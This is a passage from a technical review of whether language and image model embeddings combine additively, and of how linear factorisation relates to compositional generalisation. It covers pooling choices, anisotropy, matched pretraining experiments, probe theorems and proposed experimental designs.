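| BERT, fully trained | bidirectional | [CLS] | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| SBERT | bidirectional | mean | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI Small | not stated | not stated | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 | causal | mean | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

SBERT matches OpenAI's model on every measure, so a small bidirectional model can be as additive as a commercial one. SBERT is more additive than Llama on some measures but not others.

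Among the models without contrastive training, Llama does better than BERT on all three measures. Its retrieval score is higher by about four combinations of concepts out of 90, although it is about 60 times larger. SBERT's score is about ten combinations higher than BERT's, but SBERT uses different pooling and a different network as well as contrastive training.

### Pooling can matter more than the model

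Liu and Neubig tested the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2 on the same phrases. The first three are bidirectional and GPT-2 is autoregressive. With mean pooling, GPT-2 had the highest error ratio for every formula, which suggests that two-sided context is not the main obstacle to addition.

GPT-2 shows one small sign of the advantage that a causal mask should give. Compared with copying the right-hand part of the phrase, using a weighted sum of both parts reduced the error ratio by 4% for GPT-2 and 2% for DeBERTa, but slightly increased it for BERT and RoBERTa. Including the left-hand part therefore helped GPT-2 most, as expected if the vectors in that part do not change.

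GPT-2 may have done badly overall because autoregressive models often give the first token of a text an unusual vector. The right-hand part has such a token when it stands alone, but not when it follows the left-hand part. This difference could hide a benefit from the mask, especially in short phrases. The four models were also trained on different texts, so GPT-2's result is evidence against a large advantage for autoregressive models but doesn't prove that they are worse.

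Changing the pooling rule within one model had effects at least as large as some differences between models. For the affine map, switching from first-token to mean pooling lowered BERT's error ratio by 0.18, while BERT and GPT-2 differed by 0.14 when both used mean pooling.

Part of the benefit of mean pooling comes simply from the phrase and its parts sharing tokens. A fair comparison would therefore use the same pooling rule for every model, which Nagar and colleagues did not do.

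However, bidirectional and causal models cannot always be compared using the same pooling rule. With a causal mask, a [CLS] token at the start of the text could attend only to itself, so its vector would be the same for every phrase. The last token can be used with either mask, but in BERT it is normally a special separator token, which has a different role from the last word in GPT-2. Mean pooling is the most comparable choice if it excludes special tokens.

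### Are autoregressive embeddings more crowded?

Anisotropy could also make one type of model look more additive than another. Liu and Neubig's results allow a rough estimate of it under matched conditions, because their error ratio can be written in terms of cosines:

error ratio = (1 − cosine with true phrase) / (1 − cosine with random phrase)

They also report the cosine with the true phrase, so we can solve for the cosine with a random one. The formula that copies the left-hand part is the most useful here, because it has no fitted parameters and its prediction is simply the embedding of a real piece of text. It gives these estimates:

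| Model | Mean pooling | First token |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| DeBERTa | 0.70 | 0.995 |
| RoBERTa | 0.91 | 0.998 |
| GPT-2 | 0.98 | not applicable |

The same calculation with the right-hand part puts the mean-pooled models in the same order. GPT-2 is the most crowded, but RoBERTa is much closer to GPT-2 than to BERT, even though RoBERTa and BERT are both masked bidirectional encoders. Pooling also has a large effect. BERT's estimate is 0.36 higher with [CLS] than with mean pooling, so Nagar and colleagues' choice of [CLS] probably contributed to BERT's overlap with random pairs.

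A broader survey of model types appears to point the other way. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the effective dimension of embeddings:

effective dimension = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along principal direction i. This is the reciprocal of the sum of squared variance shares that contrastive training tends to reduce. It equals the number of coordinates when the variance is spread evenly, and it is close to 1 when one direction dominates.

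Effective dimension ranged from 1.3 to 4.4 across eight bidirectional encoders and from 4.2 to 40.7 across fifteen autoregressive models. Yadav suggests that encoders compress their representations towards the boundaries between classes, while autoregressive models have to expand theirs to distinguish thousands of possible next tokens.

The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from an effect of fine-tuning. Yadav had fine-tuned the encoders to classify film reviews as positive or negative, a task that needs only one direction in the embedding space. The autoregressive models were not fine-tuned, and they were given news articles rather than reviews. The values also vary almost tenfold among the autoregressive models, from 4.2 for GPT-2 XL to 40.7 for the smallest OPT model.

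Effective dimension also does not detect crowding caused by a large component shared by all embeddings, because it measures variance around the mean. A model can therefore have a high effective dimension and still give unrelated texts a high cosine similarity.

### Matching size, data and tokeniser

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues removed several of these confounds. They pretrained models with 210 million, 610 million and 1 billion parameters, using the same architecture, tokeniser and 100 billion tokens of English text in the same order. They trained some models on next-token prediction with a causal mask and others on masked language modelling with bidirectional attention.

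They then fine-tuned every model on each task with bidirectional attention, using mean pooling for classification and retrieval. The table gives average scores out of 100, first for the masked models pretrained with 40% of tokens hidden, then for the causal models.

| Task | 210 million | 610 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 84.9 / 82.8 | 87.0 / 83.6 | 88.2 / 82.7 |
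| Named entities | 92.1 / 92.2 | 92.2 / 92.7 | 92.5 / 92.5 |
| Question answering | 49.4 / 39.3 | 62.8 / 42.1 | 70.3 / 44.5 |
| Retrieval | 75.8 / 72.8 | 79.6 / 76.2 | 80.0 / 78.7 |

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that masked pretraining gave better task scores overall after fine-tuning, whereas one might expect worse scores if bidirectional models generally produced poorer representations. But they did not test whether phrase embeddings are sums of word embeddings, and a model can do well on these tasks without that property.

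The gap between masked and causal models also varies widely by task, which the averages don't show. At 1 billion parameters, the masked model scored 92.9 and the causal model 92.5 at judging the sentiment of a single sentence, but they scored 84.4 and 71.9 at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Much of the gap in question answering comes from one dataset, ReCoRD, on which they scored 56.0 and 4.9.

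Retrieval is the most relevant task here, because fine-tuning for it used a contrastive loss on mean-pooled vectors. After this fine-tuning, the difference between the two kinds of pretraining was small. At 1 billion parameters, the causal model scored higher on Natural Questions (88.7 compared with 87.9) and lower on MS MARCO (90.9 compared with 91.5). The only clear gap was on the long-document test, where the causal model scored 56.5 compared with 60.5.

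This pattern fits the theoretical prediction that a contrastive stage should matter more than the choice between masked and next-token training. The support is indirect because retrieval accuracy does not measure additivity, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not report retrieval scores without the contrastive stage.

The masking rate can matter as much as the choice of objective. Hiding 50% of tokens instead of 40% raised the 1-billion-parameter masked model's retrieval score from 80.0 to 82.0, a larger difference than that between the 40% model and the causal one. The ranking of the objectives can also change with the amount of training. At 610 million parameters, the causal model led on sentence classification after 2,000 steps (73.6 to 68.2) but trailed after 20,000 (82.7 to 85.6). A comparison of finished models with different training budgets could therefore favour either objective.

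Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also discuss *Seq vs Seq* (Weller and colleagues, 2025), which produced the Ettin suite of paired encoders and decoders. Weller and colleagues trained on a much larger scale, with 2 trillion tokens, and examined what happens when a model switches from one objective to the other. According to Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, their evaluation relied on generative benchmarks and was less suited to encoder tasks. It also measured task performance rather than additivity, but paired models like these would be useful for testing additivity.

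### Removing the causal mask from a trained model

Converting a decoder into a bidirectional encoder changes the mask but keeps what the model has already learned. One method is to remove the causal mask and continue with masked training. Another is to repeat the text, so that every token in the second copy can attend to all of the first. *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader et al., 2024) introduced a widely used conversion method, and adapted decoders now rank among the best models on embedding benchmarks. But these models are usually much larger than traditional encoders and trained on more data, so we can't tell from their rankings whether starting from an autoregressive model helped.

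Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues took a 610-million-parameter causal model and a masked model of the same size, each trained for 42,000 steps, and trained both for another 22,000 steps with the masked objective. The converted causal model did better on sentence classification and named entity recognition, and about equally well on question answering and retrieval. In a separate experiment with a fixed amount of training, using next-token prediction for the first quarter and masked training for the rest also worked better than masked training alone.

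The labels "bidirectional" and "autoregressive" are hard to apply to finished models, because the best models in these experiments were trained with both attention masks and both objectives. If a commercial embedding model has a similar training history, its high additivity cannot be attributed to either architecture.

Conversion could still provide a direct test of how the causal mask affects additivity. An experimenter could measure additivity before removing the mask, immediately afterwards and again after further training. The second measurement would need careful interpretation, because a model that has never used later tokens may behave erratically when it first receives them. To separate the effect of removing the mask from that of the extra training, the experimenter would also need to train a second copy of the model for the same number of additional steps with its mask in place.

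### Does a word's vector reflect the word or its context?

A model whose token vectors depend mainly on the word itself should suit addition better than one whose vectors depend mainly on context. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, compared these two influences in three models:

- ModernBERT is a masked encoder with 395 million parameters.
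- LLaDA is a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. It is bidirectional and generates text by filling in masked tokens over several steps.
- Llama 3.1 is an autoregressive model, also with 8 billion parameters.

They took nouns from sentences in a corpus labelled with word senses, and trained a probe to identify how two nouns are related, for example that a bird is a more general category than a robin. The probe scores each relation r as

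zᵣ = e(w)ᵀ Wᵣ e(v)

where e(w) and e(v) are the vectors of the two nouns and Wᵣ is a learned matrix. For a fixed first noun, each score is linear in the vector of the second, so the probe tests linear separability rather than additivity. No word in the test set appeared in the training set in any form.

Cao and colleagues removed information about the word by replacing it with a mask token in the bidirectional models. For Llama, they used the vector at the preceding token, which cannot contain the word. They removed information from context by changing the attention weights so that each token attended only to itself, or equally to every token available to it. They then trained new probes and measured how much F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1, fell. The table shows the average drop from removing the word and from removing the context.

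| Second noun is | ModernBERT: word / context | LLaDA: word / context | Llama 3.1: word / context |
|---|---|---|---|
| more general | 0.11 / 0.15 | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.06 |
| more specific | 0.07 / 0.14 | 0.04 / 0.10 | 0.17 / 0.04 |
| the whole | 0.03 / 0.13 | 0.03 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.10 |
| a part | 0.03 / 0.12 | 0.00 / 0.13 | 0.08 / 0.07 |
| a synonym | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.07 / 0.03 |
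| an opposite | 0.01 / 0.06 | −0.01 / 0.06 | 0.07 / 0.06 |

The word matters more in Llama for every relation, and context matters more in the other two models. One passage in the paper reverses this, but the abstract and conclusion agree with the table. This is the best available evidence for Nagar and colleagues' suggestion that two-sided context makes embeddings less stable.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the procedure favours this result. A bidirectional model can often guess a hidden noun from the words after it, so hiding the noun removes less information. Llama can use only the preceding words. If the noun comes early in the sentence, there may be very few of them, and context then contributes less. Both effects would appear even if the visible word influenced all three models' vectors equally.

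The relative importance of word and context also depends on the task, not just the architecture. When Cao and colleagues tested more distant relations, such as that between "gym" and "object", information about the word usually mattered more than context in the bidirectional models too. For more general categories, removing the word lowered LLaDA's score by 0.11, while removing the context lowered it by only 0.02.

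Llama had the best average score for identifying relations, at 0.24 after subtracting the score of a probe trained on random vectors. ModernBERT scored 0.20, static word vectors 0.16 and LLaDA 0.15. Cao and colleagues did not match the models for size or training data, and they warn against concluding that autoregressive models represent relations better in general. LLaDA and Llama have the same number of layers and dimensions, but Llama was trained on a larger corpus and with longer contexts. ModernBERT scored higher than LLaDA despite being about 20 times smaller, which suggests that such differences in training can matter more than both model size and attention mask.

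A more direct measure would compare a word's vector in a phrase with its vector alone. For "red ball", this is the distance from h(ball | red) to h(ball), and from h(red | ball) to h(red). Even a large change would not rule out addition, because the phrases still factorise if "red" shifts every noun by the same vector. The change harms additivity only when it depends on the particular combination of words.

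### An experiment that could separate the causes

A complete test would vary the mask, pretraining objective, contrastive stage, pooling and size while keeping the tokeniser and training text fixed. One combination is impossible in its simple form. With bidirectional attention, a model trained on next-token prediction could read the answer from the next position. That leaves three pretraining designs:

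| Design | Mask | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| A | causal | next token |
| B | causal | masked tokens |
| C | bidirectional | masked tokens |

Comparing A with B isolates the effect of the objective, and comparing B with C isolates the effect of the attention mask. In B, the model predicts a hidden token from the text before it, which is close to next-token prediction. The main differences are that the model makes fewer predictions, some of the earlier tokens are also hidden, and each prediction comes from the hidden token's own position instead of the position before it. If A and B produce equally additive embeddings, any difference between ordinary masked and autoregressive models probably comes from the attention mask.

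With three sizes and three random starting points, this requires 27 pretraining runs. The experimenter would then train four copies of each model contrastively, one for each combination of mask (causal or bidirectional) and pooling (mean or last-token), which adds 108 shorter runs. The experimenter would also keep the 27 original models and train copies of them on their original objective for the same number of extra steps, so that the contrastive models don't have an advantage simply from longer training.

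The score should reward predicting the right phrase rather than any phrase. After subtracting the mean embedding, the experimenter could compute

margin = cos(u + v, w) − average of cos(u + v, w′)

where u and v are the embeddings of "red" and "ball", w is the embedding of "red ball", and w′ ranges over phrases that share one word with it, such as "red cube" and "blue ball". A model that ignores "red" would give "red ball" and "blue ball" the same embedding, so these comparisons would reveal the problem. Untrained versions of each network would show how much of the margin comes from the architecture and pooling alone.

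If Nagar and colleagues are right about two-sided context, design C should have a smaller margin than design B, and bidirectional attention should also reduce the margin in the contrastive stage. If contrastive training is the main cause, the margin should rise in all three designs, and the differences between them should shrink. The effects could also interact. For example, the mask might matter before contrastive training but not after, which would explain why BERT does badly and SBERT does well.

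A first experiment could avoid new pretraining by using the models that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues have released, which include masked and causal versions matched in size, tokeniser and data. Measuring the margin with mean pooling would show whether the two kinds of pretraining differ in additivity at all. Repeating the measurement after giving each model the same contrastive stage would show whether any difference survives. The attention mask and objective change together in these models, so a null result could mean that their effects cancel out. A large difference would justify the compute needed to train design B.

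## Does compositional generalisation depend on linear structure?

A model generalises compositionally when it correctly handles new combinations of familiar parts. A model that has learned from red balls, blue balls and red cubes should also recognise a blue cube. Linear structure could explain this, because in a factorised space the positions of the other three determine the position of the blue cube. But some kinds of linear structure, such as linear separability, are too weak to help.

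### A separable item that a probe gets wrong

Suppose a model has these embeddings, and the blue cube is missing from the data used to train a probe:

| | ball | cube |
|---|---|---|
| red | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| blue | (1, 0) | unseen |

A maximum-margin probe places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training items on either side. The blue ball is the only blue item here, so the boundary for colour is x = 0.5.

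If the model puts the blue cube at (0.4, 1.5), the colours are still linearly separable. The quantity 5x + y is 5 and 3.5 for the blue items and 0 and 1 for the red ones, so any threshold between 1 and 3.5 works. But the probe learned its boundary, x = 0.5, without the blue cube, and it classifies the cube as red because 0.4 is less than 0.5. If the cube were at the additive position, (1, 1), the probe would classify it correctly.

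Generalisation requires a boundary learned from some combinations to work for the rest, whereas separability only requires that a suitable boundary exists once all the combinations are known. Even so, the probe would classify the blue cube correctly anywhere to the right of x = 0.5, not just at (1, 1). Proving that embeddings must factorise therefore requires a stronger condition than generalising from one training set.

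### Three requirements that force factorisation

Uselis and colleagues make such a demand in their 2026 paper on image encoders. They take a fixed encoder and train a linear probe for each attribute, using gradient descent and the usual classification loss, cross-entropy. They then set three requirements:

- Divisibility: the probes leave a region of the embedding space for every combination of attribute values.
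- Transferability: probes trained on any valid training set classify every combination correctly.
- Stability: probes trained on different valid training sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

The theorem covers k attributes with two values each, and allows two definitions of a valid training set. Under the first, any set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations is valid, which is just over half of the total. Under the second, a valid set is an anchor combination plus the k combinations that differ from it in only one attribute. With ten attributes, the first kind of set contains 513 of the 1,024 combinations and the second contains 11. With two attributes, both contain three of the four, as in the example above.

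If all three requirements hold, the embeddings must factorise, and the offsets for different attributes must be at right angles. The detailed proof uses the smaller training sets:

1. When the classes are separable, gradient descent turns each probe towards the maximum-margin direction. This is the direction of the shortest line segment between the two classes, counting weighted averages of items as part of their class. The proof scales the probe so that the nearest items on each side score +1 and −1.
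2. Let z be the anchor and z′ the item that differs from it only in attribute i. In the training set around z, z′ is alone on its side of the boundary for attribute i, so it must score exactly +1 or −1.
3. Every combination is alone in this way in some valid training set. Stability makes the probe for attribute i the same each time, so every combination scores exactly +1 or −1, whatever its other attributes are.
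4. The shortest segment from z′ ends at some weighted average y of the items on the other side. In the training set around z′, z is the lone item, and its segment ends at an average y′. Because the probe is the same, y − z′ = z − y′. Now apply the probe for another attribute, j. If items with j flipped have weight λ in y and γ in y′, the two sides of the equation change by 2λ and 2γ in opposite directions. Weights cannot be negative, so both are zero. This holds for every other attribute, which leaves y = z and y′ = z′.
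5. The difference z − z′ therefore depends only on the probe for attribute i and the direction of the flip. Flipping that attribute adds the same vector in every combination, which is linear factorisation.
6. Flipping attribute j doesn't change the score for i, so the offset for j is at right angles to the probe for i. That probe is parallel to the offset for i, so the two offsets are at right angles as well.

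### Are orthogonal factors enough?

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for attributes with two values: if the embeddings factorise and the offsets are orthogonal, every valid training set gives the same correct probes. By Pythagoras's theorem, two items that differ in both colour and shape are further apart than two that differ only in colour, so the closest items of different colours have everything else in common. For every attribute, any set containing more than half of the combinations includes at least one pair that differs only in that attribute, so the probe is always the same.

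Factorisation does not guarantee compositional generalisation if the offsets are not orthogonal. In the original grid, the colour offset is (3, 1) and the object offset is (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.71 between them. Suppose a maximum-margin probe learns colour from the red ball at (1, 1), the blue ball at (4, 2) and the blue cube at (5, 4). Its boundary is 3x + y = 9, and the unseen red cube, at (2, 3), lies exactly on it. If the object offset were slightly longer, the probe would classify the red cube as blue. A probe using 2x − y would separate the colours perfectly, but maximum-margin training on these three items does not produce it.

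A third result gives the smallest possible number of dimensions. To read k attributes with two values each, k flat boundaries must divide the space into at least 2ᵏ regions. In d dimensions, k boundaries create at most

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

regions, where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from k. This is less than 2ᵏ whenever d is less than k. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three attributes need eight, so d must be at least k.

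Having more values per attribute does not raise this minimum number of dimensions, because the values can lie in order along a line. A single boundary cannot separate "medium" from both "small" and "large", but a probe that computes a linear score for each size and picks the highest can. The minimum does rise if each score may take only two values, one for a match and one for a mismatch. Ten attributes with ten values each then need 91 dimensions instead of 10.

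### How much depends on exact stability?

The theorem depends mainly on exact stability. Suppose the blue cube in the four-item example is at (1.2, 1). The items then do not form a parallelogram, but whichever three we train on, the maximum-margin probes for both colour and shape classify all four correctly, so transferability holds without factorisation.

Stability is the condition that fails, because training without the blue cube puts the colour boundary at x = 0.5, while training without the blue ball puts it at x = 0.6. The two probes disagree only about inputs between these boundaries, which may be rare in practice. Uselis and colleagues describe exact stability as an idealisation and leave approximate stability to future work, so the theorem does not bound how far a well-generalising model's embeddings can be from factorising.

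Gradient descent keeps increasing a probe's scale on separable data, which pushes the probabilities for correctly classified items towards 0 and 1. After enough training, the probes with boundaries at 0.5 and 0.6 would give almost the same probabilities for all four items. The proof avoids this problem by fixing the scale and requiring the probes to agree throughout the embedding space.

The other assumptions limit where the theorem applies:

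- It covers attributes with two values. Uselis and colleagues extend its conclusion to attributes with more values when they test real models, but they do not prove that version.
- The encoder stays fixed while the probes change. Developers usually train an encoder once, on one dataset, and the theorem does not describe how that training shapes the embeddings.
- The readout is linear. If a non-linear network processes the embeddings further, the theorem applies to that network's last hidden layer and leaves the original embeddings unconstrained.
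- The task is to name each attribute separately. It does not test which colour belongs to which object, a problem on which CLIP's cosine similarities often fail.

### What image encoders show

Uselis and colleagues tested 28 pretrained models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. DINO models learn from images alone, while the others also learn from captions. The main tests used three datasets in which four to seven attributes vary, such as the character, background, size and texture in pictures of animals. For each model, they trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on other combinations.

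The embeddings factorised only partly, with R² between 0.4 and 0.6. Models with higher R² were more accurate on unseen combinations. This correlation held whether models were trained on 0.1% of combinations, 99.9%, or shares in between, although it flattened where accuracy was close to its maximum.

The evidence that different attributes lie at right angles is also partial. The average absolute cosine between vectors for different attributes was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for values of the same attribute. In an untrained network, the average for different attributes was 0.32, so training appears to bring the directions closer to right angles. But random directions in 768 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03.

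R² covers only the directions that the trained probes use, so it rose when Uselis and colleagues trained the probes on more combinations, even though the embeddings stayed the same. The ranking of the models changed little, but the score partly reflects the quality of the probes. Accuracy depends on the same probes, which could account for some of its correlation with R².

They addressed part of this concern by using CLIP-style text embeddings as probes, with prompts such as "A picture of" followed by a noun. The correlation appeared again, both on the animal pictures and on images described by an adjective and a noun. The contrast in angles was much smaller on the adjective–noun images. For one CLIP model, the average cosine was 0.07 between adjectives and nouns, 0.10 between nouns and 0.14 between adjectives.

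### Attributes become separable before they become additive

Training networks from scratch gives more control over the data. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers on pairs of attributes and varied how many combinations the networks saw. Adding more images of the same combinations did little to improve accuracy on unseen combinations. With three values per attribute and one combination per value, accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones, even with four times as many images.

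More combinations helped much more:

| Combinations in training | Accuracy of probes trained on all combinations | R² of factorisation | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | below 80% | low | about chance |
| 25% to 75% | about 100% | rising | 60% to 80% |
| above 75% | about 100% | above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

The middle row resembles the blue cube at (0.4, 1.5). A probe trained on every combination can recover the attributes almost perfectly, but the network's own classifier often fails on combinations it has not seen. This is good evidence that separability is not enough for compositional generalisation. It is weaker evidence that factorisation produces the later improvement, because the test also becomes easier as training covers more of the grid and includes many combinations similar to each unseen one. The accuracies are also biased upwards,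 since the researchers used the test combinations to choose the best version of each network.

The 2025 paper also proves that if the embeddings of two attributes with n values each factorise exactly, two training combinations per value are enough for a linear classifier to handle all the others. For ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 combinations out of 100. For example, the difference between the embeddings of the red ball and the red cube gives the offset from ball to cube for every colour.

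This result assumes that the value vectors together span 2n − 1 dimensions, so it does not cover sizes whose vectors lie along a line. The training combinations also need to link all the values. Suppose two of four colours appear only with two of four shapes, and the other two colours appear only with the other two shapes. Every value can still occur in two combinations, but no combination links the two groups. We could add any vector to the colours in one group and subtract it from the shapes in that group without changing any training embedding.

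Uselis and colleagues estimated value vectors in pretrained models from two combinations per value. With these vectors, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on some attributes in every dataset. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape. No model generalised perfectly, which fits the partial factorisation found in the later paper.

### Linear decoding in networks that combine tasks

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) provides evidence from outside image recognition. Multilayer perceptrons (plain feed-forward networks without attention) were trained on artificial tasks built from modules. Each module is a weight matrix. A task takes a weighted sum of a few of these matrices, applies it to an input and passes the result through a non-linear function. The network receives the input and a description of the task, and has to produce the right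 output.

Larger networks and more training tasks led to better results on new combinations of modules. Redhardt and colleagues also trained linear decoders to recover the modules from the network's hidden layer. The table shows R² scores for networks trained with 16 modules, three per task:

| How the network learns which task it is | Decoding from the description | Decoding from the hidden layer | Performance on new tasks |
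|---|---|---|---|
| Direct list of modules | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Instruction in words | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| List scrambled by a non-linear network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples of inputs and outputs | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

In the last two rows, the description does not give the modules in a linear form, but the network's hidden layer does. Linear structure in the input is therefore unnecessary if the network can produce it internally. It also isn't sufficient, because networks that generalised poorly lost the linear information in their deeper layers even when they received a direct list of modules. Across network sizes and amounts of training data, decoding accuracy and generalisation rose closely together.

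Redhardt and colleagues prove that if a network solves nearly all the tasks, and the tasks differ enough in their outputs, some function can recover the modules. That function can be non-linear, so the theorem does not establish their conclusion that successful generalisation depends on linear representations.

Linear decodability is also a weaker condition than factorisation. In an earlier example, the extra coordinate that marked only the blue cube breaks the parallelogram, but a linear decoder can give that coordinate zero weight and still recover colour and shape perfectly.

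Redhardt and colleagues then tested four image generators on 27 types of prompt, using prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt." The generators succeeded more often on prompt types whose elements a linear decoder could recover from their hidden activations. How well the decoder recovered these elements accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success, depending on the generator. But a harder prompt, such as one with three animals doing three different things, could make both decoding and drawing difficult without either problem causing the other.

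### Which tasks can a linear readout not learn?

Even an ideal additive representation helps only with some tasks. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, study representations in which the similarity of two items depends only on how many parts they share. A red ball is then as similar to a red cube as to a blue ball. They prove that a linear readout trained on such a representation scores each new item by adding one value for each of its parts and one for each combination of its parts that occurred in training.

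For an item with two parts, the only combination is the item itself, which by definition did not occur in training. Its score is therefore

f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b)

This works for tasks such as adding the values of two digits. It fails for transitive equivalence, where a model learns that A matches B and B matches C, and has to infer that A matches C. Suppose A and B belong to one group, D and E belong to another, and the pairs below are all new. Then

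f(A, B) + f(D, E) = f(A, E) + f(D, B)

Both pairs on the left match, so their scores should be positive. Neither pair on the right does, so their scores should be negative. No sum of separate values can satisfy this, for the same reason that no flat boundary could separate the diagonal pairs in the original grid.

Additive tasks can also go wrong if the representation encodes whole combinations alongside individual parts. The readout then spreads its weights over both, and the weights on the training combinations don't help with new ones. In digit addition, Lippl and Stachenfeld show that the predicted sum for a new pair is the true sum multiplied by

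m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where S measures how strongly the representation encodes each part by itself, and p is the number of digits that appear in training with every other digit. S is ½ if the representation contains nothing specific to combinations, and then m is 1. If S is 0.4 and p is 1, m is ⅔, so the readout predicts about 4.7 for 3 + 4. With three such digits in training, m rises to 0.86.

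In another task, a context cue determines which of two features decides whether an item belongs to category 1 or category 2. A linear readout can generalise in principle, but the training data may contain a shortcut. Suppose training leaves out every item whose first feature indicates category 2 and whose second indicates category 1. Of the remaining items, two thirds are in category 1 when the first feature is relevant, and two thirds are in category 2 when the second is relevant. A model that predicts the category from context alone is therefore right for two thirds of the training items but wrong for every item left out.

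Image networks trained end to end made the same kinds of error. They underestimated sums for new pairs of digits and did worse than chance on the context task with the strongest shortcut. The theory covers only readouts from fixed representations, and Lippl and Stachenfeld note that other ways of learning could overcome its limits.

### What has anyone shown for language models?

None of these studies tests whether a language model needs factorised embeddings to handle new combinations. The theorem applies to text if its assumptions hold, but its tests used image encoders. Redhardt and colleagues gave some of their networks instructions in words, but these were simple descriptions of artificial tasks.

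There is better evidence that language models contain and use additive structure. McCoy and colleagues' sums worked for some new pairings of words and roles, and their edits usually changed GPT-OSS's answers as intended. But these results do not show that the models need additive structure to handle new combinations, because non-linear layers might support the same ability in another way.

Linear decoding is not sufficient for compositional generalisation in language models. Dhar and colleagues' classifiers could recover information about an answer from hidden states even when the model did not reliably give that answer. *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (2024) shows theoretically, in a simplified model, that scale helps with a composite task when its component tasks depend on largely separate parts of the input. This may help explain why larger models combine some skills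 better, but it does not require their embeddings to combine by addition.

Language also probably needs less additivity than naming attributes does, because the correct reading of "hot dog", or the next word after "red ball", depends on the combination of words. A language model that generalises well has to represent such interactions somewhere, whereas the probes in the theorem must give "blue" the same score whatever the object is.

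### Why correlated scores do not identify a cause

The correlation across image encoders could arise because factorisation causes generalisation or because something else, most likely training diversity, causes both. In the 2025 experiments, increasing the number of combinations raised both R² and accuracy, so networks trained on different data would show a correlation even if neither property affected the other. The 28 pretrained models also differ in size, training data and objective. Many belong to the same families, so they provide fewer than 28 independent comparisons.

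An experiment that changes the data can have the same problem. In *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026), networks had learned facts that left a rule ambiguous. Adding one linking fact raised accuracy on held-out combinations to 77–100%, depending on depth, compared with 3–11% for matched networks without the link. It also reduced the error in the networks' geometry by a factor of 1.8 to 36. This is strong evidence that the linking fact caused both improvements, but it doesn't show that the better geometry caused the better accuracy, because the linking fact also determined which rule was right.

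Lippl and Stachenfeld come closer to manipulating the representation. When they placed two digits closer together in an image, convolutional networks encoded the pair more as a unit and underestimated the sums of new pairs by more. Accuracy on familiar pairs did not change systematically, so the images had not simply become harder to read. The effect was much smaller in vision transformers, and moving the digits could also have changed something other than how strongly the networks encoded individual digits relative to pairs.

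The cleanest test would change the geometry of the embeddings without changing the information in them. In the original grid, a linear map can send the colour offset (3, 1) to (1, 0) and the object offset (1, 2) to (0, 1), which turns the parallelogram into a square. The map is invertible, so it preserves all the information, and the data are the same. But a probe trained on the red ball, blue ball and blue cube now classifies the red cube correctly instead of placing it on the boundary, and only the change in angles can explain this. In a real model, researchers could transform frozen embeddings in a similar way, using only the training combinations to choose the map, and then retrain the probes. If accuracy on unseen combinations rose, the geometry would be responsible, at least for linear probes.

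## Can training for linear structure improve compositional generalisation?

Multiplying frozen embeddings by an invertible matrix changes their geometry but not the information they contain. Training with an extra loss term may change both, which makes the effect of geometry harder to isolate. Researchers have tried terms that encourage flat boundaries between attributes, sentence embeddings that match the sum of their phrase embeddings, separate coordinates for separate attributes, and simple relations between the embeddings of paired texts or successive layers. Several of these terms improve task scores, but the experiments that measured both linear structure and accuracy on unseen combinations used images, and their results are mixed.

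### Training for flat boundaries

Nagar and colleagues suggested objectives that promote linear separability. A standard choice trains a linear classifier for each attribute together with the network:

L = −Σᵢ log pᵢ(cᵢ | z)

Here pᵢ(cᵢ | z) is the probability that the classifier for attribute i assigns to the correct value. The loss is small when flat boundaries separate the values by a wide margin, but it does not constrain combinations outside the training data.

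In 2025, Uselis and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch. The networks misclassified many unseen combinations of attributes, even though the attributes were often almost perfectly separable.

### Labels that hint at shared parts

In *Complexity Induction*, Abramov (2026) changed the training labels instead. The data were small images of three shapes in four colours, with a single label such as "red-circle" for each of the 12 combinations. Two of these were missing from training. With ordinary labels, a convolutional network classified over 99% of familiar combinations correctly and none of the missing ones. This failure is weak evidence about the embeddings, because training lowered the scores of the two absent labels on every image.

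Abramov then spread each image's target over labels with similar names, using the similarity

S(a, b) = letters in shared words / letters in all the distinct words

For "red-circle" and "red-triangle" this is 3/17, or about 0.18. Red triangles and blue circles now both give some support to "red-circle", so the classifier can learn to score a red circle by adding evidence for red to evidence for a circle. When red circles and yellow triangles were missing from training, accuracy on them rose to 71% and 57%. When green circles and blue triangles were missing instead, accuracy was 42% for green circles but 0.2% for blue triangles.

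Most of this improvement came from the classifier. When Abramov froze a network trained on ordinary labels and retrained only its classifier with the spread-out targets, average accuracy on the missing combinations was 77% for one pair and 41% for the other. The embeddings already had much of the structure the classifier needed.

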